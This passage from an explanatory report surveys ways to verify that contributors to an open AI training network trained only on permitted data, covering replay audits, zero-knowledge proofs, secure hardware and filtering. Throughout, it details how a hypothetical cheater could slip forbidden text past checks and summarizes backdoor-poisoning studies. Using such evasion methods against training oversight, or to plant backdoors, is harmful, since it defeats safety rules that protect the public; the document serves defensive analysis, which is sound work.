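Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can prove the protocol secure, with or without the repair, until researchers understand deep learning better. A proof would have to fill three gaps.

One is the size of the noise. They prove that a smallest sufficient tolerance exists for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, say 99%. Calculating it would require a model of how rounding errors behave for each chip, software library and stage of training, and no such model exists. A tolerance wide enough for honest trainers may always be wide enough for some forgers too.

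Another problem is choosing which steps to repeat. Verification takes little compute only if the verifier can repeat a few steps and infer that the others are valid. To do that, the verifier must know which steps could not have produced the same results if an earlier step had been invalid. Researchers who study training algorithms have worked on similar questions but have not settled them.

The forgeries so far contain false steps that the checks miss. The last gap is that a thief might instead find a log in which every step is genuine and which still ends at the stolen model. This is easy for simple models with a single best solution, because everyone who trains one ends up with the same solution. Deep networks have many good solutions, and nobody knows whether having one of them reduces the computation needed to find a valid sequence of training steps that leads to it.

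Fang and colleagues looked for such a route and failed to find one. They tested every training picture individually, and none moved a fresh model closer to the stolen one. When they tried to manufacture suitable data, reducing the distance to the stolen model tended to make the training worse, and improving the training tended to increase the distance. A specially designed training algorithm got closer, but was still far from the stolen model after using as much computation as the whole honest run. They believe that no low-compute method currently exists, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

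An unproved assumption does not by itself disqualify a security method. Much of the cryptography that protects bank transfers rests on such assumptions, but mathematicians spent decades trying to break them before banks relied on them. Researchers found a practical attack on the conjecture behind proof-of-learning within five months. Later schemes have not solved this problem. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) repeats randomly chosen stretches of a run but still sets the tolerance by experiment, on models of at most 500,000 parameters. The paper states that its method is not a formal proof system.

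### What a safety rule needs instead

Ines, the contributor with the virology papers, did the training that the network asked for, plus extra training that she wants to hide. Jia and colleagues count a false log as a dishonest forgery only if it takes fewer resources than honest training. Hers takes more, so their conjecture would not stop her even if it were entirely true.

A log could stop her in a different way, by recording every step from the shared model at the start of the round to the parameters she submits. If a verifier repeats every step, gets exactly the same numbers and reads all the data, then the declared steps account for the whole change in the model. She may have trained a private copy on the forbidden paper, but that copy never enters the shared model. A complete and exact log would therefore show that the submitted parameters came from the declared training and nothing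 else, as a prohibition requires.

This argument fails because of the tolerance. If $\delta$ is about the size of one ordinary update, Ines can add one undeclared step on the forbidden paper between two checkpoints, and the result will probably still be close enough to pass. One step may teach the model very little, but she can repeat this before the next checkpoint and in every later round. Fang and colleagues' repair doesn't help, because it permits a discrepancy almost as large as the total change between checkpoints. If checkpoints are ten steps apart, one extra step is well within that limit.

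Repeating only some of the steps is also a bigger problem here than in an ownership dispute. Say Ines's ten million words make up 500 steps of 20,000 words each, and the forbidden paper fits inside a single step. A verifier that repeats five random steps has a 1% chance of picking that one, even with no tolerance. If she had skipped the training and invented all 500 steps, any of the five would have exposed her. Checking the steps that change the model most would be even worse than checking at random, since a step on a virology paper probably changes it no more than any other step.

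The known forgeries threaten some uses more than others. Zhang's attack depends on doctored data, which a thief can choose freely. A network that assigns the training text and publishes commitments to it would detect the doctored data, but it would lose that protection if it let contributors add their own text, as Gauntlet does.

The forgery with a near-zero learning rate is more harmful to a safety rule than to an ownership claim, because the rightful owner of a stolen model can point to an earlier date on their own log, but nobody has a competing log of Ines's round. She could train on whatever she liked, draw a straight line from the shared model to her result, and attach a list of permitted files. The log would falsely show that those files produced the model. This forgery is the easiest to block, because the network can prescribe the learning rate or use the shrinking tolerance.

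Whether there are shortcuts to a stolen model hardly matters for the data rule, because Ines knows exactly how she reached her own parameters. Her case depends on how much a verifier can detect despite the noise and how many training steps it repeats.

There is little evidence on how well replaying training steps would detect something as small as one paper. *PoTS* (2025) describes a scheme that replays language-model training steps during the run to look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Its tests used batches in which 10% to 75% of the data was poisoned. If Ines spread the forbidden paper evenly over her round, it would make up 0.05% of each batch.

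### Remove the tolerance or make forgery unprofitable

Later work has taken two approaches to this problem. The first makes training exactly reproducible, so that $\delta$ can be zero. Jia and colleagues had already suggested random-number generators whose output depends only on a starting value and not on the hardware. If every machine computed identical numbers, a verifier could compare short fingerprints instead of 144-gigabyte checkpoints, and an undeclared step would change the fingerprint however small its effect on the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) works towards this with a system that replays occasional steps exactly and is meant to determine whether a given text was in the training data. The system relies on the assumption that the trainer cannot tamper with its signing software.

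The second way out is to accept that some forgeries will pass, but ensure that a contributor who wants money expects to earn less by cheating than by doing the work. This weaker goal is called *incentive security*. It could be enough to deter Ines, who cares only about her tokens, provided that a verifier who happened to repeat the forbidden step could tell it apart from rounding error.

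## Do replay audits, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware do better?

Proof-of-learning failed because its verifier had to accept results that only approximately matched the log. Its successors remove that tolerance, shrink it, or avoid rerunning the training. Some make different chips produce identical numbers, so that any difference exposes a false step. Others rely on a mathematical proof or on a signature from the chip that did the training. The strictest could show that a contributor's update came from the declared data and nothing else, which is the evidence needed to enforce a rule against training on forbidden papers. Their overhead varies greatly, and the methods that check only a sample can easily miss a single violation.

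### Identical arithmetic and a referee

One approach is to give the same training job to two or more trainers and compare their results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Gensyn. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps. Each trainer sends the referee fingerprints of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree. That narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers rerun those 400 with finer checkpoints, which narrows it to 20. They then rerun the 20 to find the step where they began with the same parameters and ended with different ones. So far each has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

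A training step is a long list of operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The trainers now send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there or what its inputs were, the referee can settle the dispute using the model's specification and the earlier fingerprints. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs that one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

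The referee always finds the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If Ines secretly runs every trainer on the job, they can all report the same false result and no dispute begins. The network also pays for at least two complete training runs.

All this depends on honest trainers getting exactly the same numbers. When two tables of numbers are multiplied, each entry in the result is a long sum. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes the results match by adding up the terms of each sum in the same order on every chip. A chip can still work on many entries at once. Training a 1-billion-parameter model this way took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer.

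Those figures somewhat understate the slowdown, because Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software at 32-bit precision, while developers usually train large models at lower precision, which is faster. A later Gensyn project made the comparison with lower-precision training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 48 H100 processors over 29.5 days, with every step reproducible on other hardware, including ordinary gaming cards and Apple computers. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. The released run also fingerprinted the model at every step, and their throughput figures imply that including this time makes training nearly seven times slower.

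OPEN-1B comes close to what a data rule needs. The organisers published the whole training dataset, and a single seed fixes the order of every document, however many machines take part. If somebody had added an undeclared document, the fingerprint of that step would not match when an auditor replayed it. Donaghy and colleagues stress that a few texts can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a method has to catch even small additions. The full guarantee requires replaying every step, though, and they hope that many volunteers will each check a few. The run was also much more tightly controlled than an open network, since one company chose the data and the recipe and ran all the machines.

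Another way to get identical results from different chips is to round away the small differences between their calculations. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the model. The trainer and auditor usually round to the same number, but they may not when a result is near a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 0.1249 and the auditor gets 0.1251, for example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

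This worked across three types of Nvidia processor. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. But the largest model had only 117 million parameters, and its rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per step, or 10 gigabytes for a 500-step round. A dishonest trainer could also choose rounding directions that favor it. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves little room for manipulation, because an auditor needs only about 25 of the recorded decisions per step and every possible outcome still comes from the agreed data. They leave a full analysis to later work.

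### Replaying a random sample

Repeating all the training at least doubles the computation required, so other designs repeat only a randomly chosen part. The trainer must not know in advance which part will be repeated, or it could train honestly on that part and cheat on the rest.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by choosing what to check only after the trainer has committed to its results. The client first publishes the starting model, the data and the full recipe. The trainer does the work, saves a checkpoint at the end of each interval of, say, 2,000 steps, and records commitments to all the checkpoints on a blockchain, so it can't change them later. A random number generated afterwards, such as the fingerprint of a later block, selects the intervals that a committee will replay. If any selected interval fails, the trainer loses its payment and part of its deposit. The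 scheme assumes that most committee members are honest.

OVIG also allows some discrepancy, but much less than proof-of-learning does. After replaying an interval, the committee calculates the gradient on the same data for both its own final parameters and the trainer's. It then compares the two gradients number by number and checks how the differences are distributed, because a single overall distance can hide a large discrepancy in a few places. The permitted differences are based on honest runs on ten types of processor, multiplied by three as a safety margin.

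To test this, Su and colleagues built an attacker who knows the rule and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the rule allows. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. With intervals of 2,000 steps, every attack on that model succeeded against a proof-of-learning check based on overall distance, and none succeeded against OVIG. OVIG also detected a trainer's change to one text token in the input. It would therefore probably detect an undeclared virology paper, provided the committee replayed the interval that contained it.

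The evidence covers particular attacks, and the permitted differences are based on measurement rather than proof. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored state, which many training methods carry from one step to the next. The attack tests also trained only about 25 million of Qwen's 4 billion parameters. On that scale the method adds little computation. In a modelled run of a million steps with a five-member committee, replaying 5% of the intervals added 14.3%.

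*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) addresses outsourced fine-tuning, a related business in which a client pays a provider to adapt an existing model. It requires an exact match between training and audit, achieved by using the same type of chip and the same software for both. In the main test, the provider fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and committed three planted violations: a false loss, a false report of how far the model had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and caught the false movement report on the eighth. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught them too.

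In further tests, all 2,100 replayed steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly. Making the 7-billion-parameter model's training reproducible and recording it slowed the training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

The tested version leaves out three parts of the full protocol:

- *A public source of randomness.* The prototype drew its random numbers on a local machine, so outsiders cannot confirm that the draw was fair or that it came after the provider had sealed its records.
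- *Proof that each batch belongs to the agreed dataset.* The prototype checked that the provider had used the batches in its records, but not that those batches came from the client's data.
- *An enforceable penalty.* No deposit was at stake.

The missing dataset check matters most when a rule restricts the training data. Without that check, a contributor could record a forbidden paper as training data, train on it as recorded and pass the replay.

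### The odds of catching one violation

Suppose a verifier replays each interval with probability $f$, choosing independently each time. A false interval then escapes with probability $1-f$. If a contributor has $k$ false intervals, all of them escape with probability $(1-f)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

This assumes that a replay always recognises a false interval. The result is almost the same if the verifier draws a fixed number of intervals instead. When 10 of 200 steps are false and the verifier replays 10 of the 200, Xia and colleagues calculate a 40.9% chance of detection, while the formula gives 40.1%.

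| False intervals | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 20% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

These odds are good against contributors who fake work to save electricity. If a contributor fakes 500 of 1,000 intervals, replaying 1% of the run catches at least one fake more than 99% of the time. Faking only one interval would be harder to catch, but it would save almost nothing.

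Replay audits are unlikely to catch a violation that needs only one interval, such as Ines's single step on the forbidden paper. To catch it with 90% probability, the verifier would have to replay 90% of the run, which would take almost as much compute as training the model again. If the model needs to see the paper in 100 different rounds before it learns anything useful, her chance of getting caught rises to 63%.

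She can also take advantage of long intervals. A million-step run in OVIG has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and the committee replays 25 of them. Ines could do all her forbidden training inside one interval and face a 5% risk that the committee replays it. Shorter intervals would force her to spread a long violation over more of them, but they also mean more checkpoints to store and send. A large enough penalty might make a 5% risk unattractive to someone who wants only money.

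*ReplayAudit* tries to improve the odds of checking a bad step by spending about 80% of its checks on the most unusual 15% of steps, ranked by how much the loss changed and how far the parameters moved. Xia and colleagues tested the ranking on a 7-billion-parameter model, with five bad steps among 200. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate in those five steps, that 15% contained three of them in each of three runs. An auditor would need to check 19 steps for a 90% chance of including a bad one, compared with 74 steps chosen at random.

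When the provider had skipped updates instead, the unusual group contained one of the five in the second run and none in the other two. In two of the three runs, the auditor would have needed 92 checks, which is worse than choosing at random. Like proof-of-learning's check of the largest moves, the ranking would probably miss a virology paper.

### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the sampling problem and the second run. The contributor publishes commitments to its data and to the parameters before and after an update. It then computes a short proof that the agreed program, given that data, turns the old parameters into the new ones. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the data.

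The proof system writes the update as equations between whole numbers, then turns long tables of these numbers into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point. If a cheat substitutes a false line for the true one and the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, the false line has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. More complicated polynomials can meet at more points, but *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws from about $2^{254}$ possible values, so a cheat's chance is negligible.

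Such a proof takes far more work to make than to check. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, present Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive updates into a single proof of the whole run. A verifier can check that proof in about a tenth of a second, however many updates the run had. *zkDL* (2023) describes a faster system that uses graphics processors. The abstract of its first version, circulated by the IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, covers a larger network. Liao and colleagues' system works on language models but proves only the training of an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

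| System | Model | Parameters trained | Proving time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (classifies pictures) | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| zkDL, first version | 16-layer network | 200 million | under 1 minute |
| zkDL, revised version | 8-layer network | over 10 million | under 1 second |
| zkLoRA | Language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | A small adapter | 5 to 13 minutes |

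The zkLoRA times include the commitments, which take longer than the proof itself, and each update used only one text. At 13 minutes per update, a round of 500 updates would take four and a half days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a much shorter time, about 17 seconds per update for a small adapter. Each of those updates covered 2,048 text tokens, less than a tenth of what Ines processes in a step. At that rate, 500 updates would still take well over two hours to prove, compared with 20 minutes for one of Covenant-72B's rounds.

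None of these systems proves a full update of a billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed. Adapters suit fine-tuning, but training a model from scratch changes all its parameters. The largest model in the table whose parameters all changed has 200 million, and Covenant-72B has 360 times as many. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as doing it. At that ratio, proving a 20-minute round would take 139 days on the same hardware.

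Another obstacle is that proof systems work with whole numbers, while developers train with decimals of widely varying size. Xia and colleagues tried whole-number arithmetic for language models, but some numbers were too large for the format, so they went back to decimals for their replays.

Some researchers save work by proving less. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) try to avoid proving the whole training process, because that work grows with every update. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the model. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters by adding up benchmarks of the main operations. Such a proof might help enforce a rule about evaluations, but it cannot enforce a rule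 about training data because it gives no evidence about which texts the model trained on.

If full proofs of training became practical to compute, they would cover every update and leave Ines no tolerance to exploit. But her files would remain secret, so the network would need a further proof that they had passed the filter.

### Trusting the chip

Secure hardware is much faster because it doesn't repeat the training or prove it. The manufacturer places a secret signing key inside each chip. When a program starts in the chip's protected mode, the chip takes a fingerprint of the code, shields the program's memory from the machine's owner and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

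For the virology rule, the approved program could run the filter on every file, train on what passes and sign the resulting pseudo-gradient. If Ines added another step, the program's fingerprint would change. The evidence would cover all her steps and be ready as soon as the round ended. Srivastava and colleagues note that protected mode slows training somewhat. Neither they nor Su and colleagues tested attested training, and both treat it as an alternative with serious security risks.

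Secure hardware makes the network depend on the manufacturer, which decides which chips count as genuine. If the manufacturer makes a design mistake or signs a certificate for a false key, the network will accept false statements. Requiring secure hardware also excludes volunteers whose graphics cards lack it.

The other risk is that Ines could physically attack the secure chip. Cloud customers usually rely on chips in a guarded data centre, but Ines has hers at home and can open the machine. Researchers have published such attacks, some of which recovered signing keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor. With a stolen key, Ines could sign statements that the filter had run on every file, even if it hadn't, until somebody noticed and revoked the key.

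Random replays could limit the damage, because they would eventually catch someone who used a stolen key round after round. Xia and colleagues mention an earlier system, AFTUNE, that combines secure hardware with such replays.

### Would any of them fit an open run?

| Method | What a pass shows | What it assumes | Cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute resolution (Verde) | The result is correct for the agreed job | One honest trainer; identical arithmetic | At least two trainings, each slower than usual | 8 billion parameters (fine-tuning) |
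| Full replay (OPEN-1B) | Every replayed step matches the published run | Somebody replays each step | Training five to seven times slower, plus the replay | 1.61 billion |
| Rounding records | The result matches the agreed training | One honest auditor; small rounding errors | 1.2–1.4 times the usual training time, plus a slower second run | 117 million |
| Random replay (OVIG) | The sampled intervals are within measured limits | Honest committee majority; limits that suit the job | 14% more computation to replay 5% | 4 billion, with 25 million trained in the attack tests |
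| Random replay (*ReplayAudit*) | The sampled steps match the records exactly | Honest auditor; matching chips and software | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus the replay | 7 billion (audit), 14 billion (replay) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every update follows from the committed data | Sound cryptography; a program the proof system can handle | From under a second to 22 minutes per update | 200 million, or an adapter on 13 billion |
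| Attestation | An approved program produced the result | Honest manufacturer; unbroken chips | Some slowdown | Not tested in these studies |

Gauntlet lets contributors vary their settings and data, while most of these methods assume a training recipe that everyone knows beforehand. Verde requires at least two trainers to run the same job, so if every contributor has its own recipe, someone else must repeat each run, and half the network's hardware goes to duplicate work. A zero-knowledge system needs new equations for each new training method. With attestation, the network would have to approve each new program, although one approved program could let contributors choose settings and still always run the filter.

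Random replay is the most adaptable. Ines could pick her own learning rate and files, as long as she committed to them before the random draw and used software that a verifier can reproduce. A Covenant-72B round has about 24 submissions, so replaying 5% would mean rerunning one or two. Each rerun would take at least 20 minutes on hardware like the contributor's. That is feasible for a network of this size, though a five-member committee would need five times as much hardware time.

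Even so, contributors would lose some freedom. OVIG's limits may not suit an unusual training method that nobody has measured. *ReplayAudit* needs matching chips, but contributors use whatever chips they own. RepOps removes that restriction but slows everyone down, so contributors to a network that pays for the fastest improvement would have to work at a fraction of their usual speed.

The replay would also come too late to keep a bad update out. In Covenant-72B, the next round began just over a minute after training ended, but replaying a round takes at least as long as training it. By the time a verifier found the forbidden paper, the network would have averaged Ines's update into the shared model and trained further on the result. The network could still punish Ines, but to remove her update it would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard everyone's work since then.

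If Ines openly lists the review article among her files, the replay will match, so the network also has to determine what the files contain.

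## Can rewards depend on how the training data were filtered?

A network that pays Ines for filtered training needs evidence that her files contain nothing forbidden and that she trained only on those files. Checking both takes substantial resources, which is worthwhile only if filtering makes the finished model safer.

### What a filter achieves

The main evidence that it does comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model picked out of 24,453 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, and the rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates from the whole text whether a document is dangerous.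 Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers used only the list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total.

The filtered models had little knowledge of the removed subject. When a test had them rate each possible answer separately, they scored no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. They also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model failed more than ten times sooner.

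The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool would give them much of what they lacked. The test also covers harmless facts related to weapons, not the ability to make one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies that don't require it, such as obeying harmful requests.

Research published in 2026 found larger effects, but also easy ways to reverse them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual text tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew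 with model size.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, but further training on the removed sequences restored it, even in the 3-billion-parameter model, for at most about $80. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting the text to be the harder part, since the benchmark and datasets they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

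In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi report that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data needed only about 100,000 text tokens of medical papers to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting such papers. When they also pushed the model away from medical text once every 50 steps during training, it needed 2.1 million tokens.

So if a network publishes its checkpoints, filtering mainly hinders people who lack the right texts or the skill to use them. The results also suggest that a single contributor could do a lot of damage, since 100,000 text tokens (about 75,000 words) is less than 1% of what Ines trains on in a round. Other contributors' updates would dilute hers, and predicting medical papers is far from a dangerous skill, but over many rounds she might restore much of what the filter removed.

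### Three claims about the data

A verifier could ask for evidence of three different claims:

- *Ines trained on this document.*
- *Ines did not train on this document.*
- *Ines trained on nothing that she did not declare.*

Her use of a document is the easiest thing to show, because training leaves traces. Gauntlet's assigned-data test measures one such trace. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) suggest how a public trust that licensed training data to AI companies could create another. The trust would plant secret pairs in the text, such as a nonsense phrase followed by a code word, then give the finished model the phrase and check whether it produced the code word.

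It is harder for a contributor to show that she did not use a document than to show that she did. Testing how well the model predicts a forbidden paper is inconclusive. If it predicts the paper badly, she may still have trained on it long ago, or on a paraphrase of it, and if it predicts the paper well, it may have learned the contents from a permitted review. A verifier who has a list of her files can search it for the paper, but the search settles the question only if the list is complete.

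Completeness is the hardest claim to show, because it concerns every text in existence. A verifier can't test the model on documents the verifier doesn't know exist, so it has to account for the whole change in the parameters. The rule against virology papers depends on completeness.

### Seeds and recent overfitting

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem *proof of training data*. A solution is a protocol that convinces a verifier of which data produced a model. Unlike proof-of-learning, it has to withstand cheaters who, like Ines, do more work than an honest run requires.

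Choi and colleagues keep proof-of-learning's log of checkpoints and add two tools. One fixes the order of the data. The trainer takes a fingerprint $H(d)$ of every document and combines the fingerprints with a number $r$ of its choice into a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_a), r\big)$$

A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one comma in one document gives a completely different order. This blocks forgeries that rely on doctored data, because the forger has to choose every document before knowing what parameters the model will have when it trains on that document. In a token network, the shared model supplies the starting parameters, but each contributor could still derive a new document order from its files in every round.

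The other tool relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on. Let $L(d, W)$ be the loss on document $d$ at checkpoint $W$, and $\bar{L}(W)$ the average loss on similar documents that the trainer kept out of the training. The verifier calculates

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$$

Suppose the average loss on the unused documents stays at 3.20. If the loss on $d$ is 3.18 before the stretch of training that supposedly included it and 3.10 afterwards, $M$ jumps from 0.02 to 0.10. A jump on one document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples 1% of the data in each stretch and looks for the jump across the whole sample. These new checks add about 1.3% to the original computation.

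Choi and colleagues tried several attacks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| What the trainer does | What the checks find |
|---|---|
| Joins the logs of two separate runs | The parameters jump, and the overfitting to earlier data ends abruptly |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The model has not overfitted to the declared data |
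| Skips part of the declared data | Fewer documents show the jump, even when only 5% are missing |
| Adds undeclared data | The overfitting test finds nothing; retraining the right stretch exposes it |

In one test of undeclared data, Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in a single stretch of training. The parameters moved noticeably further than in neighbouring stretches, so the verifier could see where to look. Ines could try to hide the extra movement by skipping some of her declared text, though the overfitting test might then reveal the omission. She could also add less. A single forbidden paper is a very small addition, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses small additions and backdoors.

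### A signed record of every update

The system that Liu and Sharma propose in *Training Witnesses* tries to account for the whole change in the parameters. Software on the contributor's machine follows each update:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's stored state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and the new state.
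3. A random number calculated from those entries decides whether the software replays the update. As in OVIG, the draw comes only after the entries are fixed. In the tests, the software replayed 1% of updates.
4. The software adds a fingerprint of the previous record and signs the result with a key that it uses only once, so nobody can later remove or reorder records.

Each update must start from the parameters the previous one ended with. If Ines inserts an extra step between two updates, their fingerprints no longer match, even if the software doesn't replay any nearby steps.

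Fingerprinting every parameter at every step would take too long, so the software multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed set of random directions and fingerprints the much smaller result. A change to the parameters goes undetected only if it leaves that result the same, and Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter many parameters at once. They also searched for such changes in a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint detected all the attempts they report.

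The replay runs on the contributor's own hardware, so rounding differences between chips do not matter. The software also sends its record to the verifier during training, so a verdict might be ready before the network averages the updates. An ordinary replay audit would not finish by then.

Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest of which is 1/36 the size of Covenant-72B. They trained their largest model on two graphics processors, and the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

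The verifier can also use the record to check whether Ines trained on particular documents, because it contains a fingerprint of every run of text tokens of a set length. To check for a virology paper, the verifier calculates the paper's fingerprints in the same way and searches the record for them. A match shows that Ines trained on that passage. Liu and Sharma support this kind of query even when only the finished model is public, but the verifier needs access to the training data to confirm that a document was absent.

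All of this depends on the signing software. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer controls everything else on the machine, including the training script, memory and storage. They scramble the signing program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because Ines has the machine at home, as she would with secure hardware. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled code, but they chose scrambling for speed, and their timings depend on it.

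The verifier must also treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a cheater could keep restarting until the replays missed every false update. But this rule would also penalize honest volunteers whose internet connections fail during a run.

### How little text a violation needs

Random replays are good at catching violations that need many updates, so their usefulness depends on how much text a violation requires. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data with a small number of added documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough.

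The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The larger models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Teaching a model virology may also take a different amount of text than teaching it a trigger.

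The 250 documents contained about 420,000 text tokens, or some 315,000 words. Ines could fit them into 3% of a single round. If she put one in each of 250 steps and the software replayed 1% of steps, it would catch her 92% of the time. Using fewer steps would make her less likely to be caught, but Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned documents into each batch raises the number of documents needed. They suspect that a model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps before it learns the behaviour.

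The trainer may be able to take those steps without the verifier noticing. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, described how this could be done under a similar scheme of commitments and random replays. The trainer reports an ordinary number of steps for one stretch of training but takes many more, on a large amount of poisoned data. The verifier cannot detect the extra steps from the record unless it happens to replay that stretch.

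Liu and Sharma's guarantee seems to leave the same gap, because it depends on the number of false records, not on how much training each one hides. Ines might hide all 250 steps with a single false record, at a 1% chance of a replay. The record would not show that the parameters had moved unusually far, since it contains only fingerprints. A network could compare the sizes of whole updates, but she could keep hers within the normal range by spreading the work over several rounds, with a further 1% chance of a replay each time.

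### Issued shards or self-filtered files

The network could set up a filtering rule in two ways. It could filter the text itself, issue it to contributors in shards, and pay only for training on those shards. Or it could let contributors choose their own text, but require them to run the filter and prove that they ran it.

Both designs need a reliable record of the training to prevent the use of undeclared extra data. Chan and colleagues faced this problem with their data trust, because a company could train on the trust's text, so that the model learned the planted pairs, and also train on its own text. They rely on proof-of-learning to rule this out, but note that it has no formal security guarantee. They also suggest checking whether a model performs better than the amount of data issued by the trust can explain. This check might reveal a large private dataset, but it would not detect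 the addition of a single virology paper.

Issued shards do make the evidence easier to judge. The verifier already has the files and can fix their order, so it can check that a document was absent without asking Ines to reveal anything. Any text in her record that isn't from those files breaks the rule, so nobody has to decide whether it is dangerous. If she filters her own files, she has to either show them to the verifier or prove, without revealing them, that they passed the filter. She is least likely to show a private collection, which may be the most valuable thing she could contribute.

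The designs differ most when somebody disguises forbidden text. A contributor who chooses her own files can run the filter herself and reword a paper until it passes. O'Brien and colleagues' word list would let through a document that replaced the listed terms with invented ones, so their classifier would never examine it. Liu and Sharma's search looks for exact matches, so if it compares runs of 50 text tokens, changing one word in every 50 would hide a paper. A model might learn little from text in a secret code, but a good paraphrase or translation keeps almost all of the information.

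Ines can't do this with issued shards, because she doesn't supply any text. Somebody could still plant disguised documents on public websites and hope that the network collects them, and 250 documents might be enough for a simple backdoor. But they couldn't be sure their text would end up in the shards, and the network could run a better filter before issuing the shards.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that every filter either leaves some dangerous text in or removes some useful text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if developers set a stricter threshold, which also removes more of the harmless text, and train with enough computation.

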